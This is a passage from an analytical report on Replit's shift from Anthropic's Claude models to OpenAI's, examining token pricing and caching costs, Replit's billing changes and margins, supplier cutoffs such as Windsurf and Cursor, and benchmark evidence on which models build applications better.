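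40 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 800,000 + 1,560,000 = 2,360,000 tokens.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 4, which Replit's agent moved to in May 2025, at $3 per million input tokens. At that rate, the input costs $7.08.

Prompt caching, the discount for text the provider has recently processed, makes this much cheaper. With Sonnet 4, storing text for five minutes costs $3.75 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input, but reading it back costs only $0.30. Storing each of the job's 98,000 tokens once costs about $0.37, and reading back the other 2.26 million costs about $0.68, for a total of $1.05.

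Output costs extra, at $15 per million tokens. If the model wrote 500 of the 2,000 tokens that each step added, its output would cost another $0.30. The caching discount also depends on how long the customer pauses between steps. If someone goes to lunch before the last step and the stored text expires, the harness has to store all 98,000 tokens again, and that call costs $0.37 instead of about $0.04.

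Replit may have paid less than this. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, and Replit bought Claude through Google Cloud, which sends its own invoices.

### Claude and OpenAI prices in late 2026

The table below shows what the same job would cost with later models. The Claude prices are from Anthropic's list in early October 2026, except for the price of Fable 5.2, a newer model, which is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The GPT-5.6 Luna price is from OpenAI's August list, the GPT-6 prices are from its autumn list, and the GPT-6.2 prices are from its late November list. For Fable 5.2, the calculation assumes that storing text costs a quarter more than ordinary input, as it does with the other Claude models.

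| Model | Price date | Input price per million tokens | 40-step input, no caching | 40-step input, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | $3.00 | $7.08 | $1.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2026 | $1.00 | $2.36 | $0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | October 2026 | $2.00 | $4.72 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | $4.00 | $9.44 | $0.94 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | $10.00 | $23.60 | $1.79 |
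| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | $0.20 | $0.47 | $0.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Autumn 2026 | $2.00 | $4.72 | $0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | $10.00 | $23.60 | $3.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8.00 | $18.88 | $1.43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2.00 | $4.72 | $0.47 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8.00 | $18.88 | $1.88 |

Around the time Masad spoke, Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had the same list prices per token for input and output, as did their mid-range models, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. With caching, Astra's input cost nearly twice as much as Fable's, because OpenAI charged a tenth of the ordinary price to read stored text and Anthropic charged a fortieth. OpenAI narrowed that gap in November.

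The big difference was among the cheapest models. Haiku 4.5 cost five times as much as Luna for the same input.

Claude's price per token had fallen too, since Sonnet 5.5 costs a third less than Sonnet 4, but the saving on the same text may be smaller. According to fable5cost.pages.dev (2026), an independent price calculator, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 split the same text into roughly 30–35% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6. If Sonnet 5.5 does too, the saving is closer to 10%. Comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's per-token prices has a similar problem, because the two companies split text into tokens differently.

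The price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model needs to finish a job. In June 2026, Masad (2026) wrote on X that Replit's engineers had made the cost of Claude Fable "stomachable", and that its lack of mistakes made it more economical overall. Four months later, he gave cost as a reason for preferring OpenAI. Cognition likewise argued, about Fable 5.1, that a higher price per token need not mean a higher cost per task.

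In the one small direct comparison, described by MindStudio, a tester ran twelve coding tasks on both companies' top models and spent about $198 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $113 on Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The tester used a different harness for each model and turned on an intensive thinking setting for Astra, so the gap may have little to do with the models. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that OpenAI's best model was cheaper per task.

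### From checkpoints to effort-based pricing

Replit at first charged for the agent by the checkpoint, a saved point in the project's history. Each checkpoint cost $0.25, according to a June 2025 email from Replit to customers that zahirbmirza (2025) copied to a discussion site in *Replit just changed their Pricing*. A small edit used one checkpoint, and a larger task could use several. According to the training company GUVI, Replit had added a checkpoint after every ninth command the agent ran, to keep customers from paying almost nothing for long jobs.

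A flat charge is a poor fit for costs that rise as a job goes on. If each step in the example was one command, Sonnet 4's input with caching would have cost about 20 cents for the first nine steps and about 28 cents for steps 28 to 36, and Replit would have collected 25 cents for each group. It would have lost money on long jobs and could only have recovered it on short ones. Agent v2 could work for longer than its predecessor, so the product was moving towards the least profitable jobs.

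Effort-based pricing replaced the flat charge with one that depended on how much work the agent did. Replit's release notes of 4 July 2025 describe a single checkpoint per run, priced this way. New customers got the scheme on 18 June and existing ones on 2 July, according to Plushcap's *Effort-Based Pricing Recap*, a summary of a Replit post, and a simple request could now cost as little as $0.06. A long request could cost far more than before, so most of the risk of an expensive job moved from Replit to the customer.

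Customers objected at once. A petition of 7 July, *Revert Replit's Pricing model* (2025), asked for the old prices back and said the change threatened Replit's reputation as an accessible place to learn. Four days later, Replit mistakenly overcharged about 6% of its paying customers, by Plushcap's account. Replit kept the new pricing, but in its *Effort-Based Pricing Recap* it apologized, promised to reimburse the full cost of every affected checkpoint, and offered $10 in credits to all active members who had used the new pricing.

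Some customers objected more to the principle than to the amount. On Replit's forum, the customer who started *Really not a fan of "effort based pricing"* had paid $1.04 for eight minutes and 23 actions. Another member replied that the old scheme would have divided the work into four or five checkpoints, costing $1.00 to $1.25. If those 23 actions were all commands, the nine-command rule would have produced about three checkpoints, costing 75 cents. The bill was therefore probably close to what the old scheme would have charged. But the customer was paying the agent to fix something it had broken, and under effort-based pricing, longer repairs cost more. A model that makes fewer mistakes then saves the customer money even if its tokens are expensive.

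Customers complained again after Agent 3 came out in September 2025. Briefly's *Replit infuriating customers with surprise cost overruns*, a summary of press coverage, describes large weekly bills and small charges that added up as the agent started subagents to review, plan and check its work. Customers who edited existing applications seemed to fare worst.

The arithmetic supports this. If the agent first has to read an existing application and so starts with 100,000 tokens instead of 20,000, the cached input for the same 40 steps costs about $2.28 instead of $1.05 at Sonnet 4's prices.

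Replit later let customers choose how much to spend. Economy mode cost roughly a third as much as Agent 3, and Turbo mode up to six times more, according to *Replit Agent*, a guide by the software vendor Respan. Replit still charges for paid work by effort, but its current billing guide says the agent asks for confirmation before starting a paid action.

### What was left after the model fees

In *Replit's Margins Illustrate the High Costs of Coding Agents*, from 2025, The Information reported that Replit's gross margin had ranged from negative 14% to 36% that year, and blamed the cost of the models behind its agents. At the low end, Replit was paying $114 in direct costs for every $100 of revenue, and its investors were covering the difference. At the high end, it had $36 left after direct costs. Its annualized revenue had risen to $144 million in July 2025, according to a person close to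 the company.

Sacra's interviewee in Replit's finance team put the margin at 23%, which is inside that range, and said ordinary software companies can keep 70–90%. If a 23% margin applied in July 2025, Replit's direct costs were running at about $111 million a year. That sum would include hosting and other companies' models, so it is only an upper limit on the Claude bill.

According to AI Directory's summary, Masad said at TechCrunch's StrictlyVC event in San Francisco in 2026 that Replit had been "gross margin positive" for more than a year. Delimiter's *Replit CEO discusses Cursor deal, Apple conflict, and staying independent* (2026) dates the event to 30 April, which would mean margins turned positive no later than April 2025. This fits The Information's report if the loss-making months came early in 2025. It would also mean that margins turned positive before effort-based pricing began,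 so the new pricing may have protected an existing margin.

A "positive" gross margin could be barely above zero, however, and Masad was explaining why Replit didn't need to sell itself. Gross margin also depends on what a company counts as a direct cost. The Information has reported that some AI startups book part of their model fees as marketing, which makes the margin look better without changing the total loss. There is no evidence that Replit does this. Replit's rival Cursor had a gross margin of negative 23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, according to the same report.

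From these figures, Claude and the other models appear to have been a heavy expense, but one Replit could bear. By mid-2025 customers were paying for most of it through usage charges. The cost of the models probably still limited what Replit could offer for free, which is why the price cut of July 2026 mattered.

### Free Mode and the Luna price cut

On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1.00 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6.00 to $1.20 per million output tokens, according to a table in *GPT-5.6 API pricing changes*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Until then, Luna's input price had been the same as Claude Haiku 4.5's. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that customers had become much more interested in price and that cheaper Chinese models were adding pressure. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs core products at OpenAI, told Forlini that the cut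 came from running the model more efficiently. OpenAI's *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* named routine coding among the work that such prices could make economical on a large scale.

Free Mode needed a price this low because Replit pays for it. Requests in this mode don't use the credits in a subscriber's plan, so Replit has to cover every token from the fixed monthly fee. If all of a $20 subscription went to cached input, it would cover about 19 of the 40-step jobs at Sonnet 4's prices, about 57 at Haiku 4.5's, and more than 280 at Luna's new price.

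Replit has also limited how much free usage it pays for. For Core and Pro subscribers, the free allowance resets every five hours and has a weekly cap, according to Replit's documentation. When a paid mode would do better, the agent tells the customer, who can refuse to switch.

OpenAI agrees with Catasta that the price cut made Free Mode possible. Its *Replit expands access to software creation with GPT‑5.6 Luna* (2026) describes model cost as one of the last barriers to making software creation widely accessible, and quotes Masad thanking OpenAI for cuts that let Replit offer the mode to millions of people. The piece is promotional, but the sequence of events and the arithmetic support the claim that the price cut made Free Mode possible.

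Free Mode did not necessarily take much demanding work away from Claude. OpenAI's description of it focuses on planning, exploring ideas and quick answers, which subscribers do before they start to build. But OpenAI also says that Replit can send harder tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger OpenAI model, so a request that began on Luna could stay with OpenAI when it became difficult. Even with the temporary price cut OpenAI made two days after Free Mode launched, Sol cost $4 for input and $20 for output, the same as Claude Opus 5.5 by early October.

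### The 65% saving from model routing

Intelligent Model Routing, a paid alternative to Free Mode, followed on 26 August. Subscribers turn it on by selecting Auto in the Power or Max mode, according to Replit's guide. The 65% saving was relative to the previous version of Max Mode, Replit's most expensive setting.

Replit's announcement names no provider on either side of the comparison, so the 65% shouldn't be read as the difference between Claude and OpenAI. A company could have saved that much without leaving Anthropic. At the list prices of early October, a company that had used Fable 5.1 for everything would have cut its bill by 65%, before caching, by moving about 81% of its tokens to Sonnet 5.5. Replit may have done something quite different, but the published figure isn't enough to tell.

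The announcement also leaves out the number of tasks, how Replit judged the quality of the results, and whether the cost was Replit's own or the customer's. Replit had an incentive to choose a baseline that made the saving look large. Still, a large saving is plausible, because an expensive model that handles every step will spend much of its time on searches and small edits that a cheaper model can do.

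### How far does cost explain the move?

Cost explains Replit's choice of Luna for Free Mode very well. Replit wanted to give subscribers an agent without billing them for its use. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, and Anthropic's cheapest current model cost five times as much as Luna for input. Since subscribers now start in Free Mode, this choice alone could have moved many requests from Claude to OpenAI.

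Price is a much weaker explanation for replacing Claude in demanding work, where list prices were equal or, with caching, lower at Anthropic. In June, Masad had defended Fable as economical. Replit could also have used Luna for light work and kept Claude for the rest, since model routing is designed to manage that kind of arrangement.

A private discount from OpenAI could change this conclusion. When Free Mode launched, OpenAI and Replit told Forlini that they were planning several more products together, and a supplier may well offer such a partner better terms than the public gets. Neither company has disclosed a discount. If OpenAI did give Replit a large one on its strongest models, cost could have been a good reason to prefer them for difficult jobs as well.

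## Did Anthropic become a less suitable partner?

Masad also gave the quality of the partnership as a reason for turning away from Anthropic, but he gave little detail about what was wrong with it. He could have meant slow support, late access to new models, too little capacity, a refused discount or competition for the same customers. His other two reasons are easier to check, because price lists give some idea of cost and tests can compare the models' results.

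Some of these worries would have been reasonable, judging by Anthropic's dealings with other companies and one interruption that affected Replit. But we can't infer from this which worries, if any, Masad had in mind.

### Anthropic's products for Replit's customers

Anthropic sells its own coding agent, Claude Code. Like Replit Agent, it lets Claude edit files and run commands, but Anthropic made it for programmers, who have somewhere to run the result and can step in when something breaks. It therefore competed more directly with Cursor than with Replit. The difference matters less as models improve, because a programmer who no longer reads the code uses Claude Code much as a Replit customer uses Replit Agent.

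A supplier that also competes with its customers has a price advantage, which can hurt them even if the supplier doesn't intend it to. If Anthropic spent $60 running Claude for a set of jobs and charged Replit $100 for them, Replit would have to collect more than $100 from its own customers to make a profit. Anthropic could sell the same work through Claude Code for $80 and still make a profit.

Replit couldn't avoid this competition by changing suppliers. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes developers running Claude Code on cheaper models, including OpenAI's, to save money. Those developers wanted Anthropic's harness without its model, so Anthropic could compete with Replit for customers like these even if Replit stopped using Claude.

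Anthropic also makes products for people who don't program. Its chat application can turn a description into a small interactive program, which overlaps with the simplest things people make on Replit. In January 2026 Anthropic announced Cowork, which a briefing listed in The Information's *Microsoft Moves to Respond to New Threats From Anthropic* calls a virtual coworker tool. Cowork is for office tasks, so it competes with Replit mainly when a company uses it instead of having a small internal application built. Claude Design overlaps more with Replit's business because it competes with Replit Design.

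The briefing of 11 June 2026 reported that customers were worried about Anthropic's power in general as well as its competing applications. The one-line summary in The Information names no customers. Replit fits the description, but so would many other software companies that had built a product on Claude, so the briefing doesn't show that Replit was among those complaining.

Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen restricted their use of Anthropic over fears about data, according to another headline in The Information. Replit has to send parts of its customers' projects to whichever company runs the model, so a similar concern would be understandable, especially about a supplier that makes competing tools. But that concern would also apply to OpenAI, and there is no sign that Masad raised it.

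### Windsurf and the question of supply

Competition from Anthropic would be less of a problem for Replit if Anthropic kept supplying its models. The best-known reason to doubt that it would keep doing so is that it cut off Windsurf in June 2025. Windsurf was still independent then, and neither it nor OpenAI had confirmed a sale. OpenAI's purchase later fell through, and Cognition bought Windsurf instead.

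Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) gives a reason besides the shortage of computing power. It quotes Jared Kaplan as saying that Anthropic wanted to focus on "customers who are going to sustainably be working with us". The Decoder reports that Anthropic was expanding its capacity with new infrastructure from Amazon. Both reasons make sense, because a company that can't serve everyone has to choose, and few would give scarce capacity to a rival. Still, Anthropic acted on a reported sale, which left Windsurf very little control over its own position.

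Windsurf warned customers of short-term shortages of the older Claude 3 models while it added replacement capacity, according to The American Bazaar. It removed direct access to those models for free and trial users, who could still use them by connecting their own paid Anthropic account. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to use that instead. Anthropic had earlier launched Claude 4 without giving Windsurf direct access to the new models.

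The same decision favored Replit, which had moved its agent to Claude Sonnet 4 by the day after Anthropic released the model. Judged by early access, Replit had a very good partnership with Anthropic in the same weeks that Windsurf was losing its own.

Kaplan's remark about sustainable customers may have become less comforting to Replit by August 2026. When Free Mode launched that month, Catasta told Forlini that Replit was working "more and more closely with OpenAI". If Anthropic still ranked customers by how long it expected them to stay, it now had a reason to rank Replit lower. There is no evidence that Anthropic did so, but the possibility makes Masad's complaint harder to interpret, because a worse partnership could have resulted from Replit's turn to OpenAI as easily as it could have caused it.

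### The Fable 5 interruption

The supply problem that most clearly affected Replit came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month, and Replit had just built High Effort mode on it when it became unavailable. The model returned around 1 July.

The direct loss was probably limited to customers who wanted Fable for their hardest jobs and had to wait or accept another model. Power mode had been running on Claude Opus 4.7 since April.

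Replit was in an awkward position because it had advertised a mode whose main component it could neither supply nor exactly replace. Tying a product more closely to the newest model increases the harm when that model becomes unavailable. A different model in the same harness may plan differently, cost more or less, and make different mistakes, so customers wouldn't get quite what they had chosen.

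How much the episode counts against Anthropic depends on its cause. Holding back a model to fix a safety fault would be responsible, even if inconvenient for customers. A capacity shortage would be more worrying for a customer planning to grow, and a government order would be outside Anthropic's control. Without a firm account of why Fable 5 became unavailable, the interruption is good evidence that Replit was vulnerable to losing access to a model, but not that Anthropic had treated it badly.

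Any supplier will have some small failures. *Anthropic Models Facing Issues* (2026), a page on the outage tracker Pingoru, shows that Replit reported a problem with Anthropic models in Replit Agent on 2 December 2026, and rates the incident as minor. Replit wrote that it had found the root cause and was "pushing a fix", which suggests that the fault was at least partly in Replit's own software. Other incidents listed there from the preceding month involved paid upgrades, voice input, publishing and chat on mobile phones. One month is too short a record to compare model providers, but it gives no reason to think that Claude was the main cause of Replit's outages.

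### OpenAI also competes and cuts customers off

OpenAI was a more enthusiastic public partner than Anthropic in the second half of 2026. OpenAI and Replit announced Free Mode together, with a statement from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Catasta called it "the first of many launches" the companies would do together. Anthropic had given Replit similar attention a year or two earlier.

But OpenAI also competes with its customers, since it sells ChatGPT and Codex, a coding agent. In his statement for the Free Mode launch, Altman looked forward to a world in which anyone with internet access can build a product or a startup. That fairly describes what Replit sells, and OpenAI could offer more of it directly. Thibault Sottiaux also talked to Forlini about adding more value to ChatGPT. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has the price advantage of a supplier that competes with its customers.

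OpenAI's treatment of Cursor is the closest match to the Windsurf case. On 28 August 2026, nine days after the Free Mode launch, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, which SpaceX had bought. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust of Elon Musk's companies as the reason. OpenAI wrote that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now also part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. If both claims are true, OpenAI had better grounds for caution than a rumor about a sale. But xAI is also OpenAI's direct rival, and OpenAI and Musk had been fighting in court, so it is hard to know how much of the decision was about compliance rather than not helping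 a competitor.

The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it was giving the maximum notice the contract provided, which came to 76 days. That was considerate towards developers who needed to change their tools, but OpenAI also refused to supply future models in the meantime, including Astra, its next major release. For a coding product, losing new models can matter almost as much as losing old ones, since customers can switch to a competitor that has the new ones. Windsurf had faced the same problem with Claude 4.

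It is unconfirmed whether Cursor lost access on 12 November. *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (Moon, 2026) and *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) both reported the plan in August, and OpenAI had called the date a proposal. The case is therefore solid evidence that OpenAI was willing to withdraw its models, but weaker evidence of what happened to Cursor's customers.

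Cursor had an alternative because it was already offering Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI division in July, as Constantin reported. Replit has no large coding model of its own and no parent company that makes one, so if a main supplier cut it off, it would have to send the work to another outside lab.

Both cutoffs followed a sale or a reported sale to a rival. Replit was still independent in October 2026, so it was not in obvious danger from either supplier. But if it later agreed to sell itself to a large AI company, it could lose access to the other labs' models while the buyer was still valuing it. That risk makes some possible buyers less attractive and gives the labs some influence over Replit's future without an ownership stake.

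On this evidence, Masad's complaint about the partnership is plausible but largely unsupported. Anthropic had become a stronger competitor and had shown it would withdraw access from a customer it no longer trusted to stay. OpenAI had done much the same in both respects. Replit may have had private reasons to find one company easier to work with, such as better terms or faster help from engineers, but the public record doesn't show that OpenAI is the safer supplier.

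### Would a new main supplier make Replit less dependent?

Replit's worry about relying on a few providers dated from 2023, and Masad was still discussing the subject in 2026. The venture capital firm a16z, which had invested in Replit, brought him together with Alex Atallah of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many labs' models through one service. According to a16z's description, they discussed why AI may come to look less like one all-purpose model and "more like an ecosystem of specialized models".

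Both guests stood to gain from that future. OpenRouter is useful because there are many models to choose from, and Replit's ability to pick a model for each task is worth more if no single model is best at everything. The idea also fits what Masad had said elsewhere that year about dividing work among several companies' models. None of this would be a reason to replace one dominant lab with another.

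Changing its main supplier mostly shifts Replit's dependence to another company. Free Mode, which runs only on OpenAI's Luna, is the clearest example. If OpenAI withdrew Luna or restored its old price, Replit would need another model cheap enough to give away. It could run Free Mode on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it would have to pay far more or cut the allowance by roughly four fifths. A third company might offer a better substitute, but switching to it would require testing and some changes to the harness.

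Model routing reduces the dependence more, provided that it actually divides work among several labs. To send jobs regularly to different providers, Replit has to maintain instructions for each of them, which it avoided doing in 2025. It also learns how each model performs on real requests. If one provider then raises its price or loses a model for a few weeks, Replit can move some of the jobs without first rebuilding its product. Providers know this, which should help Replit in negotiations.

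The router could still send nearly everything to one company if that company is ahead on all three of Replit's stated criteria. To keep a real alternative, Replit might have to give a second provider some work that the first could do slightly better or more cheaply. This would have no visible benefit until something went wrong, so it would be easy to cut.

Replit therefore probably depended less on any single lab in late 2026 than in 2025, mainly because it had added OpenAI while keeping Claude available. If it had stopped working with Anthropic altogether, as Masad said on stage it had, it would have given up one of its best alternatives to OpenAI and some of its bargaining power with OpenAI.

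## Did OpenAI's models build better applications?

Masad's remaining reason was performance. On stage in October 2026, he said that OpenAI's Sol and Astra models consistently did better than Claude at building vibe-coded applications from scratch, on both an internal benchmark and a public one.

He didn't say which Sol he meant, and OpenAI had released several that year, so a result for one may not hold for another. The newest, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out around the end of September. According to the *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026), OpenAI described it as close to Astra at coding for about a fifth of the cost.

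### ViBench, Replit's public benchmark

The public benchmark was probably ViBench, which Replit built with Georgian, an investment firm that owns part of Replit and led its March 2026 funding round. According to Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check*, the two companies anonymized applications that people had built on Replit and wrote plain-English requirements for similar ones, such as a booking system for a barber shop. The requirements don't specify which database or framework to use.

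The team also wrote test plans describing what a user would do with the finished product. An automated evaluator carries out each plan in a browser and ignores the quality of the code. If the task was to build the party game Mafia, for example, the evaluator plays a round and checks that the rules work.

*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps, but an application passes only if everything works. If errors were independent, an evaluator with a 1% error rate would misjudge at least one step in about 18% of applications with 20 steps, so small differences in pass rates are little evidence that one model builds better applications than another.

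The differences have been small. In the paper, which covered 15 applications and nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 got 45.7% of its attempts fully right on the first try and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 41.9%. Those percentages match 48 and 44 successes out of 105. If the attempts were independent and the two models equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than half the time.

By May 2026 both companies had newer models, and Vaezipoor reports scores of 87.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 86.5% for GPT-5.5. These scores come from building 24 applications from scratch, a different set of tasks from the earlier one, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The 1.3-point gap between the models is smaller than the value of a single application, which is about four points.

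Claude was slightly ahead on both dates, but the results are best read as a tie. Neither set includes Sol or Astra. ViBench's makers add new models as they come out, so Masad, speaking five months later, may well have seen scores in which OpenAI had moved ahead. But a clear and consistent OpenAI lead would have been a change from the pattern up to May.

Replit had no obvious reason to design ViBench to favor OpenAI. Michele Catasta presented it at Anthropic's developer conference, in a session Anthropic lists as *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026). According to Vaezipoor, Replit runs the benchmark about ten times a week to test performance and cost before changes reach customers. That makes it more relevant to Replit's product than most public tests, but Replit's engineers could also unintentionally tune their software to ViBench's particular tasks.

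### The internal benchmark and the production figures

Nobody outside Replit can check the internal benchmark. Masad gave no tasks, scores, model settings or sample size.

Replit may well have such a benchmark. When it introduced model routing in August, it wrote that it tests many companies' models on real tasks and uses the results to decide which model gets which work. Choosing the wrong models would lose Replit money and annoy its customers, so it has good reason to test carefully. But Replit was also planning several joint launches with OpenAI, which is a reason to want more evidence than a remark on stage. The phrase "consistently better" also leaves the size of the lead unclear, since it could be one point on every test or twenty.

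*Free the models: Harness design at the frontier*, a post Replit's engineers published on 29 September 2026, gives data from one week of Replit Agent's production work for each of several models, including Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Astra. Production data has a big advantage over a benchmark because it covers what customers actually ask for, including vague requests and half-finished projects. It can show whether a model copes with real demand at a tolerable cost. It is much less useful for comparing models whose weeks fall on different dates, because Replit changed the product several times that summer.

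On 31 July Replit began letting customers choose the agent's primary model for a task. Customers may choose the strongest model for their hardest jobs, which would make it look worse than it is. On 19 August Free Mode became the default, and simple requests started going to Luna. Catasta told Fortune that many tasks "don't require the frontier-level intelligence". Moving those tasks to Luna left the stronger models with a harder mix. Model routing changed the mix again a week later.

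Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of easy jobs and 70% of hard ones. In a week when 60% of its jobs are easy, it succeeds 85% of the time. If most of the easy jobs then go to Luna, so that only 20% of the model's remaining jobs are easy, its success rate falls to 75%. Someone comparing the two weeks could conclude that the model had got much worse, even though only its mix of jobs had changed.

This problem would tend to make Fable 5, released in June, look better than Astra, released in September. It matters less for Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out within days of each other, but customers could still have given them different work. Replit had run a fairer kind of comparison before, when it tried out Agent v2 alongside its predecessor. A similar trial that assigned Astra and Fable 5.1 at random would give much stronger evidence about which model builds better applications.

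### How a harness changes the ranking

Even a fair test inside Replit Agent would show only which model works better with Replit's harness. A model trained on one edit format may make more mistakes with another, and one that tends to read a lot before starting will do badly if the harness gives it too little to read.

The harness can greatly affect a model's results. The investor Tunguz reports an April 2026 comparison by the security company Endor Labs, which ran the same models in different harnesses within a week. GPT-5.5 produced working code 61.5% of the time in OpenAI's Codex and 87.2% of the time in Cursor. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 91.1% in Cursor. Claude therefore led by almost 26 points when each model ran in its maker's harness, but by about four when both ran in Cursor.

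Tunguz concludes that harnesses affect performance more than models do, and attributes this to how Cursor selects and caches text. Better selection could plausibly raise the success rate, but caching, which makes the work cheaper and faster, shouldn't make the code more correct. The conclusion also rests mostly on one model's results, because Opus gained only four points from the same change of harness.

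Later results suggest that the strongest models depend less on the harness. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) examines tests by the business software company Ramp, which ran each model in its native harness and then in a generic one with only a command line. Claude Fable 5.2 went from 73.4% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 67.8% to 71.2%. GPT-6.1 Terra, another OpenAI model, fell from 70.4% to 60.6%. Terra therefore beat Opus 5.5 by almost three points in their native harnesses but lost by more than ten in the generic one. Both rankings are valid, but Replit uses neither kind of harness and would care about how the models perform in its own.

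An experiment by Naresh Jain, described in *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Jain had GPT-6 Sol build the same backend service ten times with an elaborate harness and ten times without it. All 20 attempts passed all 178 checks, but the harness raised the cost per attempt from $0.41 to about $2.68. A cheaper model succeeded three times out of ten without the harness and every time with it. The experiment covered one well-specified task, and a repair shop owner's request would be far vaguer.

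Published comparisons can mix scores from different harnesses without making it obvious. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) charts results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, where OpenAI reported a score of 88.0 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic reported 84.3 for Claude Fable 5 on a different harness. On that harness, GPT-5.5 scored between 81 and 83, below Claude Fable 5.

If Replit did find OpenAI's models consistently ahead, its harness may have been part of the reason. Engineers had fitted the harness closely to Claude in 2025, which should have helped Claude, but it is unknown how much they had since reworked it for OpenAI's models.

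### An independent test of building from scratch

The independent benchmark closest to Masad's claim is Vibe Code Bench, from the testing company Vals AI. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 web applications, half of them held back as the final test, with 964 tasks for a simulated user to attempt in a browser. Each specification is less than a page of non-technical language. The model gets up to five hours or 1,000 turns, along with a database, a test version of the payment service Stripe and a dummy email server. This setup is quite similar to what Replit Agent provides.

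All the models work in the same harness, a modified version of the open-source OpenHands. A browser agent then tests each application, and a second model reviews every failure before it counts. An application's score is the share of its tests in which every step works. The table gives results from Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) for the main Claude and OpenAI models, as of 3 December. "October" marks the models that were available when Masad spoke.

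| Model | Available | Score | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | October | 80.9% | $19.73 | 61 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 78.7% | $33.37 | 58 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 78.5% | $35.77 | 96 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 77.5% | $38.51 | 39 min |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 76.6% | $6.07 | 35 min |
| Claude Fable 5 | October | 75.3% | $41.71 | 62 min |
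| GPT-6.1 Sol | October | 75.1% | $6.23 | 75 min |
| GPT-6 Sol | October | 71.6% | $26.36 | 39 min |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 83.5% | $22.13 | 41 min |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 79.5% | $3.23 | 48 min |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 78.6% | $7.92 | 44 min |

Among the October models, three from Anthropic beat Astra, and the best of them cost about half as much as Astra per application. Both versions of Sol scored below Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model. The gaps at the top are narrow. Fable 5.1's lead over Astra is equivalent to about six of the roughly 480 browser tasks in the final test, and another run might reverse it. But a consistent OpenAI advantage would be very unlikely to produce this table.

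Masad couldn't have seen these exact figures in October, because Vals AI regraded the existing applications under a stricter standard on 23 November. An application now passes a test only if every step works, whereas 90% of the steps used to be enough. The models' order may have been somewhat different under the old standard. OpenHands is also not Replit's harness, and the Endor Labs figures show how much the choice of harness could matter.

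OpenAI's position improved a great deal after Masad's remarks. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, dates its results for Fable 5.2 to 9 November and for the GPT-6.2 models to 17 November. On Vals AI's test, GPT-6.2 Sol scores within about four points of Fable 5.2 and costs a seventh as much. It also beats every October Claude model except Sonnet 5.5, at a sixth of Sonnet's cost. GPT-6.2 Sol could easily be the better choice for a company that builds applications by the million, but that is an argument about value for money, and Masad had listed cost as a separate reason.

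### Changing code that already exists

Masad's claim was about new applications, but a customer may keep changing an application for years after building it. The shop owner who wanted a booking page will later want to add a second mechanic or take deposits.

Zhong and colleagues tested models on building applications from scratch and on adding features to them. Adding a feature was easier than building from scratch when the model started from a clean, working version of the application. When models had to extend code they had written themselves, seven of the nine did worse because of their earlier mistakes. Replit's customers usually need a model to extend its own code. A model that is better at first builds could therefore be the worse choice over the life of a project if its code is harder to extend.

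In most outside tests on existing code, Claude matched or beat OpenAI's models on quality, though many tests used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a generation old by October. The web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 solved 92% of its test runs and GPT-5.6 Sol 84%, a difference of about five runs out of 63. Sol cost about $0.52 a run, a little over a quarter of what Opus cost, and Rails called it the best combination of accuracy, price and speed.

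A software team made the same trade. Superconductor's *GPT-5.6 lost our coding benchmark. We switched to it anyway* describes a test built from substantial changes that the company's engineers had already made to their product. The models got a description of each change but not the engineers' solution. Claude Fable 5 clearly produced the best work, but the team adopted Sol for daily use because it was faster. Replit could have preferred a model for the same reason, but that would not mean the model built better applications.

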